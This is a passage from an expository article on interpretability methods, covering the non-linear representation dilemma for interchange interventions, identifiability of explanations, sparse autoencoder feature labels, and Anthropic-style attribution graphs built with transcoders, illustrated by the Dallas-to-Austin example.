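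A non-linear φ might find the carry that DAS missed, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They assume that the inputs are countable, that every input produces a different state at each layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some state at each layer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

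These assumptions are mild for language models, and they allow the map φ to perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since each prompt has its own state, φ can identify the prompt from the state and compute the algorithm's variables. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return a state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The swaps then succeed even if the network never computed those variables.

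Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They used the task with John and Mary (IOI) and an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. A non-linear map reached nearly perfect accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to be able to do the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was almost perfect at every checkpoint. The accuracy of a linear map followed the model's own performance much more closely.

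This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with flexible probes, but here the map also writes to the model.

Testing on new material helps detect overfitting. When the training and test prompts used different names, the non-linear map failed on the test prompts. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting. RAVEL's results are harder to dismiss because DAS uses a linear subspace and scored 56.5% on cities and other entities it had not seen in training, compared with 57.3% on new prompts about familiar ones. In early layers, however, the subspaces for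 a city's country didn't generalise to new cities.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team has since improved the benchmark's scores for causal variables with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The organisers kept the final test inputs private, so memorising the training pairs wouldn't be enough to score well. But a non-linear map can also compute part of an answer itself, and that computation can carry over to similar inputs. Fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from the map.

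### Many explanations for the same swaps

Restricting the map to straight directions still doesn't single out one explanation. Suppose DAS finds a two-dimensional subspace for the continent, with Q = [q₁ q₂]. Rotating the two vectors within their plane gives QR, where R is a rotation, and

(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ

Every swap of the whole plane gives exactly the same result as before, so these swaps can support a claim about the plane, but not a claim that q₁ stands for one thing and q₂ for another.

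Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart an equivalence class, and argue that researchers should state which class their experiments identify. An ablation that changes the output supports a claim about that ablation on the tested prompts, but doesn't show that the behaviour arises only in the removed parts. Hochman and colleagues, for example, found a second path for most facts.

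Data can limit what an experiment identifies as much as the method does. Joshi and colleagues describe texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can separate them. The same could happen with a city's country and language. Swapping Paris for Tokyo changes both, but swapping Geneva for Zurich changes only the language, and swapping Berlin for Vienna changes only the country. If a method still can't separate the two attributes with many pairs like these, the cause is more likely to be the model's states than the data.

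The same objection applies to labels for sparse autoencoder features. A description may accurately predict when a feature is active, but Joshi and colleagues note that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. Another dictionary might also reconstruct the states equally well from different features. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational, but see an advantage over DAS in that they can reveal concepts the researcher didn't think to look for.

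Some researchers think uniqueness is unnecessary and judge features by their usefulness, for example in changing a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method can work on a benchmark and fail on new prompts, and that knowing what the evidence identifies helps predict when this will happen. The pragmatic view seems reasonable for a single edit that someone can test directly, but less convincing for the claim that a model recalls a fact through a particular variable.

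### From Dallas to Austin

RAVEL and the benchmark start from variables that the researchers chose. Anthropic's attribution graphs start from features found without labels, and try to show how they combine to produce an answer. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a computation instead of reconstructing a state. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output as a sum of a few features:

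m = Σ f_i d_i + e

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is the direction it writes, and e is the error, the part of the MLP's real output that the features miss. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

To build a graph for one prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the real run. Each feature's input is then a constant plus contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the errors. These contributions become the arrows of the graph. Keeping the errors as separate nodes makes the graph reproduce the real output exactly, but these nodes have no incoming arrows or labels.

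*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The researchers grouped related features by hand and found two main steps. First, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Then the Texas features and features that promote the name of a capital together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin", so the model doesn't rely only on these two steps.

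The labels come from reading texts in which each feature is active, so they need a causal test. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features from a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", and with Georgia features it changed to "Atlanta". This is close to an interchange intervention on a variable called "state", although the researchers adjusted the strength of the features instead of simply copying their values.

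Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space gave similar evidence in Claude 4.5 models, using a readout that doesn't rely on transcoders, so the intermediate step is less likely to be an artifact of one method. The swaps don't confirm every arrow in the graph, since a swap can produce the predicted answer even if some of the smaller contributions are wrong.

Sparse features were often worse than neurons at isolating a known attribute in the benchmark, which is a reason for caution about the features themselves. The results don't apply directly, though, because the benchmark tested autoencoders on hidden states, not transcoders on MLPs. The Dallas experiment was also an easier test. It checked whether changing the U.S. state changed the capital, whereas RAVEL would also require the model's other answers about Dallas to stay the same.

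The errors can be large. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and left out the error terms, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. They report that the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, even a successful graph doesn't show why the last position attends to "Dallas".
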